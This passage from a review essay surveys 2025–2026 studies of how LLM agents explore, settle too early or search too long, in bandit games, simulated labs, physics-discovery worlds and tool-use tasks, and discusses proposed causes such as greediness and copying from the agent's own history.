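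The drifting game was harder for the models. People had lower regret than all the models and standard algorithms, and the three basic models did much worse. Thinking reduced regret considerably, bringing Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to the human level. The thinking models still showed almost no directed exploration, but they may have kept their regret down by exploring randomly, which can also reveal that a neglected option has improved. The models tended to exploit most heavily around round 50 and adjusted only after the payoffs had clearly changed. The upper-confidence-bound rule had a similar problem because it assumes that payoffs stay fixed.

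Besides exploring too little, models can cut back on exploring at the wrong rate. Zhang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly cut back at all, that o3-mini did so too fast, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking came closest to the theoretical optimum.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found a similar gap in a task where players test objects to discover which ones cause an effect. Some of the best models inferred the hidden rule almost as accurately as people, but they often explored less efficiently.

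### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in a 50-round game where agents chose which of two peers to give arithmetic questions to. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agents often settled on one peer early, whether or not it was the better one.

The upper-confidence-bound rule typically sent moderately more questions to the better peer, whereas the models usually sent nearly all of them to one peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but often settled on one peer too.

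Choosing the wrong peer is understandable in this game, because even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would be tied or ahead more than a quarter of the time. The models are more at fault for settling on a peer within the first few rounds, when they had almost no evidence. The stakes were low, however, because always choosing the worse peer means an average of five fewer correct answers out of 50.

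The prompt already included the three elements that had worked for GPT-4 in the five-button game: each peer's success rate, a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored, and an instruction to reason carefully. It also included a statement that the peer with the higher success rate was probably more reliable, which may have encouraged the agent to commit. Either way, the combination that worked in the five-button game did not work in this one, even though both are bandit games.

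A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B tested whether the model lacked a strategy or could not carry one out. The peers' success rates were now 60% and 40%, and the researchers counted how often the model mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the normal prompt, no better than picking a peer at random and never switching. Giving the model the upper-confidence-bound formula cut the share to 23%, and giving it the scores computed by a calculator cut it to zero. With the calculator, though, the model only had to pick the larger number, so that result shows only that it could follow an exploration strategy it was given.

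### Models from 2026

More recent experiments suggest that a model's choices in these games depend heavily on how the options are presented. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with fixed payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only their names. Because the payoffs were fixed, trying each option once was enough to find the best. The researchers measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

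When the names were random strings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.15, the same as the upper-confidence-bound rule. But when the worst option was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game. OLMo-3.1-32B reached 1.00 in one story. Rank names misled Gemini much less, with a regret of 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the game was about recommending clothes and the misleading names drew on real-world knowledge. There were only ten runs per condition, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

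A model can therefore explore well when the options have neutral names but barely try the others when one has a promising name. Adding a warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore made the models try more options. This usually helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were accurate.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests the most recent models in a simulated laboratory. It gives five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein variants. Only about 7% of the variants work at all, and each measurement is slightly noisy. For each measurement, the agent either tries a new variant or measures an old one again. As in the face cream example, only the quality of the final pick counts. The study uses an artificial set of variants and two sets of real protein data with scrambled names. The table compares the artificial set with data for a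 protein called GB1. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in both.

| Player | Repeat measurements, artificial | Final pick | Repeat measurements, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
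| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The simple rule tries small changes to its best variant so far. The comparison somewhat favored it, because the researchers chose its number of repeat measurements afterwards to maximize its results. How the models split their budgets mattered a great deal on GB1 but hardly at all on the artificial set, where DeepSeek V3.1 made the best pick of the five while using 91% of its measurements on repeats. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different variants per campaign, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried 3.9. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the simple rule.

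Karim and Keon traced DeepSeek V3.1's apparent extreme fixation to a lack of good alternatives. Most of the new variants that it and Gemini 2.5 Flash thought of did not work, so both models fell back on the few that did. A list of ten untried variants changed how often the three heavy repeaters measured old variants again, while a running summary of past measurements and a description of how good variants cluster had little effect. On GB1, the list raised the final picks of DeepSeek and Gemini by more than three points each. However, the list also ranked its suggestions with a simple statistical model, so it supplied some judgement along with the extra options.

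Gemini 3.1 Pro tried plenty of variants on the artificial set, but in 78% of its campaigns it chose a winner it had measured only once. Thinking longer did not prevent this, even when it used over 16,000 tokens before a single round of orders.

Stronger reasoning helps in some search tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out the rules of a small hidden machine by testing which strings of symbols it accepts. Reasoning models did much better than other models but were far less efficient than classic algorithms, and performance fell sharply with larger machines.

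### What carries over to real work

Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that models that fail in simple games will probably also fail in harder settings, but that remedies that work in simple games may not transfer. For example, it is easy to summarize a simple game by computing the average reward per button, but there is no equally obvious way to summarize a week of debugging.

The first half of that argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model's background knowledge is often its main advantage. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had almost no regret when the rank names were accurate, less than the upper-confidence-bound rule had. Real candidates come with informative names, error messages and code, so an agent that explores poorly among five identical buttons may still choose well among five suspicious functions. It may also do worse if the function that looks most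 suspicious is not the cause of the problem.

Bandit games also leave out the work of developing an option, so they don't test whether an agent can estimate its own chance of succeeding at that work. A button in these games gives a reward 60% of the time whoever presses it, whereas the two best Firefox bugs were valuable to Mythos Preview and possibly worthless to Sonnet 4.6. An agent doing real work has to make this estimate for each candidate, and a single try may use up much of its budget.

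Richer simulations show agents stopping too soon. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) tested two small open models on finding details in images. Giving up or answering prematurely accounted for 75% of one model's failures and 85% of the other's. *SpatialWorld* (2026) compared GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.4 on 609 simulated physical tasks, such as household chores and travel. GPT-5 completed 78 and GPT-5.4 only 40. GPT-5.4's failed runs lasted a median of 11 steps, compared with 22 for GPT-5's, and most ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task done or declaring that it had failed. A newer model can therefore explore less than its predecessor. But these failures are not necessarily cases of fixation, because an agent that quits early has abandoned every candidate, including the salient one.

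## Do agents fixate on long, realistic tasks?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to recover from a poor first choice, but agents often don't use them. In studies that classify failed runs, the share of failures that might be premature fixation ranges from 5% to about 80%, depending on the model, the task and how broadly the researchers define it. Agents also make the opposite mistake. In one experiment, most agents kept using a broken search tool after recognizing that its results were useless.

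### Hidden rules in OdysseyArena

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 15 models in four simulated environments where the agent has to work out the rules by trial and error.

- In **Turn On Lights**, the agent has 200 steps to switch on every light in a network. Each switch works only when certain other lights are on or off, and a failed attempt produces the same message whatever the reason.
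- In **AI Trading**, the agent trades stocks for 120 steps and has to learn which market factors move which stocks.
- In **Energy Dispatch**, the agent runs a power grid for 120 days. The output of wind and solar power follows hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days.
- In **Repo System**, the agent has 120 steps to get a software project running by installing compatible packages. Installing one package can change or remove another.

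Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall, succeeded in 44% of its runs on Turn On Lights, compared with 82% for people. It succeeded every time when the researchers gave it the rules, so its difficulty was discovering them. On Energy Dispatch, it succeeded in 30% of runs without the rules and 17% with them, so something other than discovering the rules must have held it back.

Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and classified them by hand. They found limited exploration in 38 runs (81%), memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in 2. A run could have several faults, and at least 18 must have had both limited exploration and memory problems, because 38 and 27 add up to 18 more than 47. In some of those, the agent may have tried the right alternative and then lost track of the result.

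Limited exploration is also a broader category than premature fixation. The researchers use it to cover both settling early on a mediocre strategy and failing to test hypotheses systematically, and they don't count the two separately. In one of their examples, light 3 works only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The agent switches on light 2, sees that light 3 now works, and concludes that only light 2 matters. The inference is hasty, but nothing the agent has seen so far contradicts it. It would become premature fixation if the agent kept its rule even after light 3 failed to respond.

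The scaffold may have contributed to the problem. To save space, it kept the agent's past actions and their results but dropped its earlier reasoning, so an agent that had thought of three possible rules at step 10 would no longer see them at step 11.

Starting again often helped. Gemini solved 77% of the Turn On Lights tasks at least once in four attempts. Xu and colleagues examined 16 tasks that it solved only some of the time, and attributed the differences between attempts mainly to unstable exploration, meaning that Gemini could find the right experiments but didn't do so reliably. Lucky guesses explained only two of the 16.

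Gemini failed about 53% of its runs in the three environments with success and failure counts. If the 47 runs are typical of those failures, roughly 43% of all those runs failed with limited exploration. The rate of premature fixation must be lower, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Hidden laws in DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) tests whether agents can discover the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as one where invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent can release test particles and observe their paths. It can also propose a law and have a tool fit the constants to the data. At the end, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

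Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best. Opus 4.7 passed 26% of single attempts and solved half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% of attempts and solved 36% of the worlds. To find out why the models failed, Wiemann and colleagues looked at 55 runs per model on 11 of the worlds. Opus 4.7's predictions were too inaccurate in 30 of these runs, and GPT-5.5's in 20.

Opus 4.7 classified these failures by summarizing each transcript and choosing the main fault from a list of seven that the researchers had written in advance. It was therefore judging its own runs as well as a competitor's, although the researchers released its output so that others can check it.

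| Main fault | Opus 4.7 (30 failures) | GPT-5.5 (20 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Simulation code broke down when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Tested only what the leading hypothesis predicted | 8 | 1 |
| Wrote code that did not match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
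| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

The closest category to "held on to the first hypothesis", though not an exact match, is testing only the leading hypothesis. It accounts for 27% of Opus 4.7's failures and 5% of GPT-5.5's. A broader count that added runs where the agent dismissed a real effect, ignored the fitting tool or misjudged when to stop would raise these shares to 57% and 15%. Of all 55 runs, including successful ones, the narrow count gives 15% for Opus 4.7 and 2% for GPT-5.5, and the broad count gives 31% and 5%.

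Some individual runs show fixation more clearly than the categories do. In the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Another world had three kinds of particles that exert different forces. All ten runs there failed, each ending with a law that treated the particles as identical. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but then discarded the idea as overfitting and went back to treating them as identical.

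Wiemann and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-5.5 as the model that tends to lock in a law early, based on tests with different numbers of rounds. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7 with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but its explanations and pass rate barely improved beyond 4. Its predictions kept getting more accurate, as we would expect if it chose a law early and then refined the constants. Opus 4.7 kept improving and overtook GPT-5.5 at 16 rounds. An evaluation with few rounds would therefore have favored the model that settled sooner.

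The table suggests another explanation for GPT-5.5's plateau. In nine of its failures, the main problem was that it never considered the right kind of law. An agent that has thought of only one kind of law will keep refining it, much as DeepSeek V3.1 kept measuring the same few proteins because it had no good alternatives. In at least one run, though, GPT-5.5 had reason to look for another law. Four fits in a row left about the same large error, but it did not change its approach. Another eight failures came from its simulation code. In several of those, it had found the correct force, so it failed at development rather than selection.

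### What agents find when they explore freely

In the studies above, the agent has a goal, which makes it hard to tell whether it can't explore or just doesn't. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the goal and gave agents up to 100 steps to learn as much as possible about three text-based environments involving household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from raw materials.

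For each environment, the researchers listed checkpoints that a competent explorer should discover, such as locations, important objects and actions that are possible there. Their measure of coverage is

coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

They also had each agent summarize what it had learned and gave the summary to Qwen3-4B, a small model, which then attempted tasks in the same environment. Without a summary, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 23.4% of the tasks. The table shows averages over the three environments.

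| Explorer | Steps used | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 points |

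Some agents had low coverage because they stopped early, and others because they used their steps poorly. GPT-4.1 stopped with almost two thirds of its steps unused. In the science environment, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly all its steps, about as many as Opus 4.5, but covered 34% of the checkpoints, compared with 89% for Opus 4.5. Ye and colleagues found that the open models often repeated themselves or stopped too soon.

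Exploring first helped only when the explorer was good at it. Opus 4.5's summaries raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by more than a third, while summaries from the open models slightly lowered it. Even the better explorers did harm when they had only ten steps, presumably because a partial picture of the environment can be misleading. The comparison also somewhat favors exploring first, because the exploration steps didn't count against the task's budget.

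The last two rows of the table show models that Ye and colleagues trained with rewards for completing tasks. This training made the models much better at the tasks but reduced their coverage. When the researchers alternated it with training that rewarded coverage, the models did better on tasks too. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2% without a separate exploration phase, and to 79.5% with one. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%.

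However, high coverage does not rule out fixation. Opus 4.5 explored widely when told only to explore, but an agent with a goal may still fixate on the first promising candidate, as Sonnet 4.6 may have done on Firefox 147.

### Information the agent doesn't know is missing

An agent can also overlook something because its tools hide it. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) analyzed 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks included changing flight bookings, handling returned purchases and managing medical records. The researchers broke each task into small steps and labelled the first one that went wrong, so that they didn't also count the later errors it caused.

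Failure to gather necessary information accounted for 30% of GPT-4.1's failures, 27% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 29% of o3's. Song and colleagues call these exploration failures, but most of them don't look like premature fixation. In the medical tasks, for example, the tool for retrieving a patient's records returned only some of them by default, and agents often carried on without realizing the history was incomplete. They had no competing hypothesis to neglect and no sign that anything was missing.

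The remedy was also different. Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many the agent had already seen. With this and their other changes to the tools, GPT-4.1's failures of this kind on 30 medical tasks fell from ten to zero. The agent kept looking once the tool showed that there were more records to find. Four of the tasks then failed because the extra reading used up the budget.

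Most of the other failures were also unrelated to fixation. Song and colleagues use "exploitation failure" for mistakes with information the agent already has, such as miscalculating an average or breaking an airline's rules. Their use of "exploitation" differs from its meaning in bandit problems.

### Searching for too long

Agents should sometimes search less, although premature fixation suggests they should search more. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a search tool stops working. Seven agents answered questions that required combining facts from two documents, using at most eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. In others, it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right.

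The researchers regularly asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful, so the question couldn't affect its behavior. Where they recorded these judgments, agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually searched until their budget ran out.

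This hurt performance because the agents could sometimes already give the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them, but when left alone, it answered only one.

The original prompt did not mention the budget or explain that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the agents both facts. The three smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then answered more often, but mostly on their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the models typically waited until the sixteenth and did no better. Waiting does no harm if searches carry no penalty, but these models still waited when each search deducted 5% of the value of a correct answer.

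To test whether evidence affected the decision to stop, the researchers compared agents at the same step in their runs:

Δ = P(answer | all results judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ should be positive if an agent stops because useless results are piling up, and zero if it just counts steps. For the four general-purpose open models, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02 with the original prompt. A negative value can be rational, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. But in a separate analysis that accounted for this, each additional useless result made the smallest models very slightly less likely to stop.

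Other prompt changes altered when agents stopped but didn't make them much more responsive to the evidence. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it stopped too early. On 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results. A reasoning mode had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B, which answered from memory on 97% of questions where the tool never worked, up from 11%, but also gave up early on many questions where the tool would have recovered.

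A scaffold rule did help every model by forcing an answer after five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless. All of them did better on questions where the tool never worked. Averaged over all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. However, the researchers chose the threshold of five for tools that recover within three failures, so the rule could force an answer too soon when a tool takes longer to recover.

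Searching too long and fixating can also be the same behavior. An agent that keeps querying a broken tool is in one sense gathering more information, but it is also sticking with a failed option. To make this clearer, the researchers added a slower backup tool that worked. When the main tool never worked, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after the first useless result. Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Llama's behavior is premature fixation in the usual sense, because it had recognized that one option was failing and neglected another that would have worked.

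### When looking costs money

Agents can also cut their search short because information is expensive. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where an agent has to request each piece of product information separately. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents chose between coffee products. The researchers varied how clearly they stated the goal and whether each request for information cost a simulated $10.

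| Goal | Chose lowest unit price, free information | Chose lowest unit price, $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and information was costly, the models often didn't check the package weight, which they needed to calculate the unit price. They also often skipped the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Some still skipped the weight when the researchers put the whole price in one field.

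With a vague goal, skipping the check may well have been the better decision, because paying $10 to learn the weight of a packet of coffee would rarely save a shopper that much. When the instructions explicitly asked for the lowest price per weight, the models usually paid to find out. The experiment shows that cost and wording strongly affect how much an agent investigates, but the drop from 89% to 29% does not measure how often agents fixate.

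### Do stronger models judge better when to move on?

An agent that settles too early and one that searches too long can both respond too little to new evidence. GPT-5.5 kept refining a law after four poor fits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept searching after five useless results. Telling every agent to explore more would therefore be a poor remedy, because it might help agents that settle too early but would probably make those that search too long worse.

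Habit seems to play a part in when agents stop. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studied coding agents that wrote programs to play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization, and were not told about any budget. Each model had its own typical session length, which hardly changed between games. For six of the seven models tested on several games, each model's median session lengths across games were within 15% of each other. The agents also responded to evidence, ending sessions sooner once scores had stopped improving. For seven of ten models, habit and evidence together predicted the end of a new session better than habit alone did.

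Some signs suggest that stronger models do better. Claude Opus 4.5 covered far more of its surroundings than the smaller models did. In the broken-tool experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, decided when to stop partly based on the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the scaffold's rule would have made it answer. In *Compiled Agency*, OpenAI's Astra seems to have been an exception to the habitual session lengths. It solved the task quickly, checked the result and stopped.

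Size alone, however, does not seem to be enough. Qwen3-32B recognized useless results as well as the smaller models did, but it answered only 19 of 284 questions after five such results. A newer model can also do worse. GPT-5.4 gave up on simulated physical tasks much sooner than GPT-5 did.

Failure counts are a poor guide to the trend because stronger models fail less often and on harder problems. Limited exploration could make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures even if it happens less often overall. Xu and colleagues classified failures only for the strongest model they tested, and Wiemann and colleagues only for the strongest two, so neither study can show whether weaker models fixate more.

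## Why do agents settle too early?

The best-supported cause of early settling is greediness, meaning that models gather too little information even when they could use it well. Researchers have proposed other causes, but the evidence for them is weaker or more mixed. Most of the experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of what can cause early settling than of what causes it in the newest agents.

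### Greedy choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models do poorly in bandit games. It tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in games of 50 steps with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. One of its measures was coverage, the share of buttons that a model presses at least once.

With 10 buttons, the smallest model covered 40% of them on average, and the two larger models covered 65%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three covered only about 25%. Coverage hardly grew after the tenth step. A player who pressed buttons at random would cover more than 99% in 50 steps. With 20 buttons, the larger models covered at most 45%, and a random player would cover 92%.

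If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, a model that tries 65% of the buttons on average never presses the best one in about a third of games, however well it compares the ones it tries.

The models still earned much more than a random player, because they concentrated on buttons that had given high rewards. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower cumulative regret than the upper-confidence-bound rule. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, since the rule spends its first 20 steps trying each button once. But a real agent with a budget of 50 steps would face the same limit, so some of the models' greediness was sensible.

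The researchers had the models try every button once at the start to test whether they were bad at gathering information or at using it. This helped more than any other exploration aid they tested, and the largest model performed almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule. That model could choose well once it had a reward from each button, so its main weakness was trying too few buttons on its own.

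### The gap between knowing and doing

A model may also work out that it should explore and then not do it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest one. The calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. Even then, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. The researchers define the greedy choice as the highest-scoring button among those already tried. It differs from the right choice only when the rule favors an untried button, so the model worked out that it should try something new and then pressed a familiar button.

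A similar gap appeared in the broken-tool experiment, where agents called the search results useless but kept searching. The bandit experiment can't show whether the model would have thought of exploring by itself, because the instructions supplied the strategy. The gap may also depend on how the model gets the scores. In the game with two peers, Qwen2.5-7B did follow the rule when a calculator supplied the scores.

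Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely. The smallest model's coverage rose by about 12 percentage points, after an initial dip. Coverage reached 70% when training also rewarded pressing untried buttons, compared with 50% without that extra reward. In a separate test, the smallest model did about as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule after training on examples of it. Training can therefore reduce greediness even in models this small. But the researchers trained and tested the models on the same kinds of games, so the improvement might not carry over to a task like debugging.

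### The pull of the agent's own history

An agent usually rereads its earlier actions before choosing the next one, and it may repeat an action just because that action appears often in the record. In ordinary runs, this is hard to tell apart from greediness, because the most frequent action is often also the one that looked best.

Schmied and colleagues separated copying from greedy choice by writing artificial histories. Each history began with random choices and then repeated one button up to 100 times, regardless of the reward. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and mostly made greedy choices instead. Copying therefore explains the smallest model's behavior much better than the largest model's. The researchers suspect that copying comes from pretraining, where models learn to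 continue existing text. Reinforcement learning reduced copying, but it remained common after a button had been repeated many times.

Early settling can also happen within a single answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2026) found that models sometimes commit to an answer early and use the rest of their reasoning to justify it. This pattern strongly predicted flawed reasoning across tasks and model sizes. That correlation alone doesn't show that early commitment causes the flaws, because a confusing problem could produce both.

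For longer runs, Mehta and Datta looked for signs of settling by comparing hidden states, the activations that a model computes while processing text, across ten runs of each question. At each step, they calculated:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in run i, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The researchers checked whether questions whose runs had more similar hidden states also had runs of more similar length. At step 4, the correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35, so more similar states went with more consistent run lengths. This explains about 12% of the differences in consistency between questions. The correlation was absent at steps 1 and 2, as we would expect if runs settle around the third or fourth step. The correlation also appeared in two other models and on a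 second set of questions.

A simpler explanation for much of the link between hidden states and consistency is that the runs had found the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers accounted for this similarity, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. The link also vanished on the harder half of the questions, where settling too early would presumably do the most damage.

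Mehta and Datta also built a detector that uses the hidden states at step 4 to predict how consistent the complete runs will be. Its score is the chance that it ranks a consistent question above an inconsistent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten runs per question, it scored 0.97 at separating the most consistent fifth of questions from the least consistent fifth. With three runs, it averaged 0.81. The detector could help an evaluator decide which questions need more runs, but it can't distinguish right commitments from wrong ones.

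The main evidence for that last point is a comparison between questions the agent got right and questions it kept getting wrong, but some of the "wrong" answers may have been right. The agent failed all ten runs on 23 of the 100 questions. In a later experiment with more lenient answer matching, the unmodified agent was consistently right on 89 of the same questions, so at least 12 of the 23 went from always wrong to consistently right, probably because of the matching. This comparison is therefore weak support for the conclusion, though the conclusion still makes sense because agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

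That later experiment tested commitment more directly. At step 3, the researchers told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. Run lengths varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was about the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. If commitment did much harm, accuracy should have dropped. But most of the questions were easy for the agent, so a bad commitment had few chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

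In the original summary of their paper, Mehta and Datta described agents that settle on one reading early and spend the rest of the run defending it. In the current version, they acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its course. This lock-in is still a plausible cause, and it would explain why JafariRaviz and colleagues often got better results from four short runs than from one long one.

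### The order of processing inside the model

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) suggests that models choose before they have worked out what each option could lead to. The study used the game Little Alchemy 2, where players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, so random guessing soon stops working.

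In 500 attempts, GPT-4o discovered an average of 35 elements, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, and Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177. The 29,493 human players averaged 42 elements within their first 500 attempts. But 90% of them stopped before reaching 500, and players made only about 159 attempts on average, so the comparison understates how well people explore.

Two possible reasons for choosing an element are uncertainty and empowerment. Uncertainty is higher for elements the player has rarely used. Empowerment measures how many further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Fitting these two quantities to the players' choices showed that people used both, but most models gave almost no weight to empowerment. Only o1 gave it more weight than people did.

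To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the layer's activity with units, only a few of which are active at a time. The unit that best tracked uncertainty was at layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the one that best tracked empowerment was at layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The unit that best predicted the model's choice was at layer 1. The researchers conclude that the model may already have decided by the time it processes empowerment.

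This evidence doesn't show that the model decides early. Llama tended to choose elements it had rarely used, so any unit that tracks past use will help predict its choices, even if the model makes the decision much later. Uncertainty may appear early simply because it depends only on how often the player has used an element, whereas empowerment depends on what the element means.

The researchers also switched off the units to test whether they affect behavior. Without the empowerment unit, the model relied on empowerment even less, which is causal evidence that the unit matters. This is also evidence against an early decision, because a unit at layer 72 could not influence a choice that was already final at layer 1. Without the uncertainty unit, most of the model's moves were invalid, so we can learn little about its strategy from that test. Making the units more active also hurt performance.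 Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

Results from reasoning models indirectly support the broader idea that models choose too quickly. DeepSeek-R1 reached nearly human performance, and Pan and colleagues describe its reasoning as long and repetitive, with frequent checks of past attempts, whereas GPT-4o's was quicker and less detailed. When a model writes out its reasoning, its conclusions become input for its later choice, so information that emerges in late layers can still affect that choice. But reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, and o1 may have memorized recipes from a popular game. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect on its attempts and follow a strategy hint, its average rose from 35 to 43 elements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

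### Wrong beliefs about the task

An agent might explore little because it misunderstands the task. If it expects only a few attempts, or thinks every attempt counts towards its score, sticking with a decent option is reasonable.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a purchasing task. The agent has 100 attempts to find the best combination of deals within a budget, but it isn't told how useful each product is. After each attempt, it learns how many workers its purchases would support. Its score is its best result as a percentage of the best possible one. The exploration rate is the share of its proposals that are distinct.

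The standard prompt already described exploring all options thoroughly as "critical", but Gemini 1.5 Pro often repeated itself and had the lowest exploration rate of the non-reasoning models tested at the time. The researchers ran the model again with two more informative prompts. One stated that there would be 100 attempts, and the other added that only the best plan would count.

| Prompt | Exploration: basic | Medium | Hard | Score: basic | Medium | Hard |
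|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% | 46% | 35% | 62.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| States the number of attempts | 23% | 26% | 41% | 47.3 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Also states that only the best plan counts | 28% | 29% | 52% | 50.3 | 20.4 | 11.1 |

Neither prompt consistently increased exploration. It rose on the hard level, fell on the medium one and barely changed on the basic one. The average score over the three levels fell from about 45 to 29 with the first prompt and 27 with the second. With only 12 instances per level, the drop was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

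These two misunderstandings therefore can't fully explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro explored so little, but they may matter for other agents. In the simulated coffee shop, for example, a clearer goal made agents much more willing to pay for information. The *EconEvals* prompts also tested only whether the agent knew certain facts, and an agent can know that it has 100 attempts without planning for them.

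Newer reasoning models repeated themselves less on the same task. On the medium and hard versions, o4-mini explored more than o3-mini, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview explored more than o4-mini. But Fish and colleagues found no clear relationship between exploration rate and score.

One likely reason is that the measure counts any change as a new plan, so an agent could reach 100% with tiny changes to its first idea. The agents' notes suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often made small adjustments, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview more often swapped many units of one product for many of another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 on the hard version, compared with 75.6 for GPT-5 and 49.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

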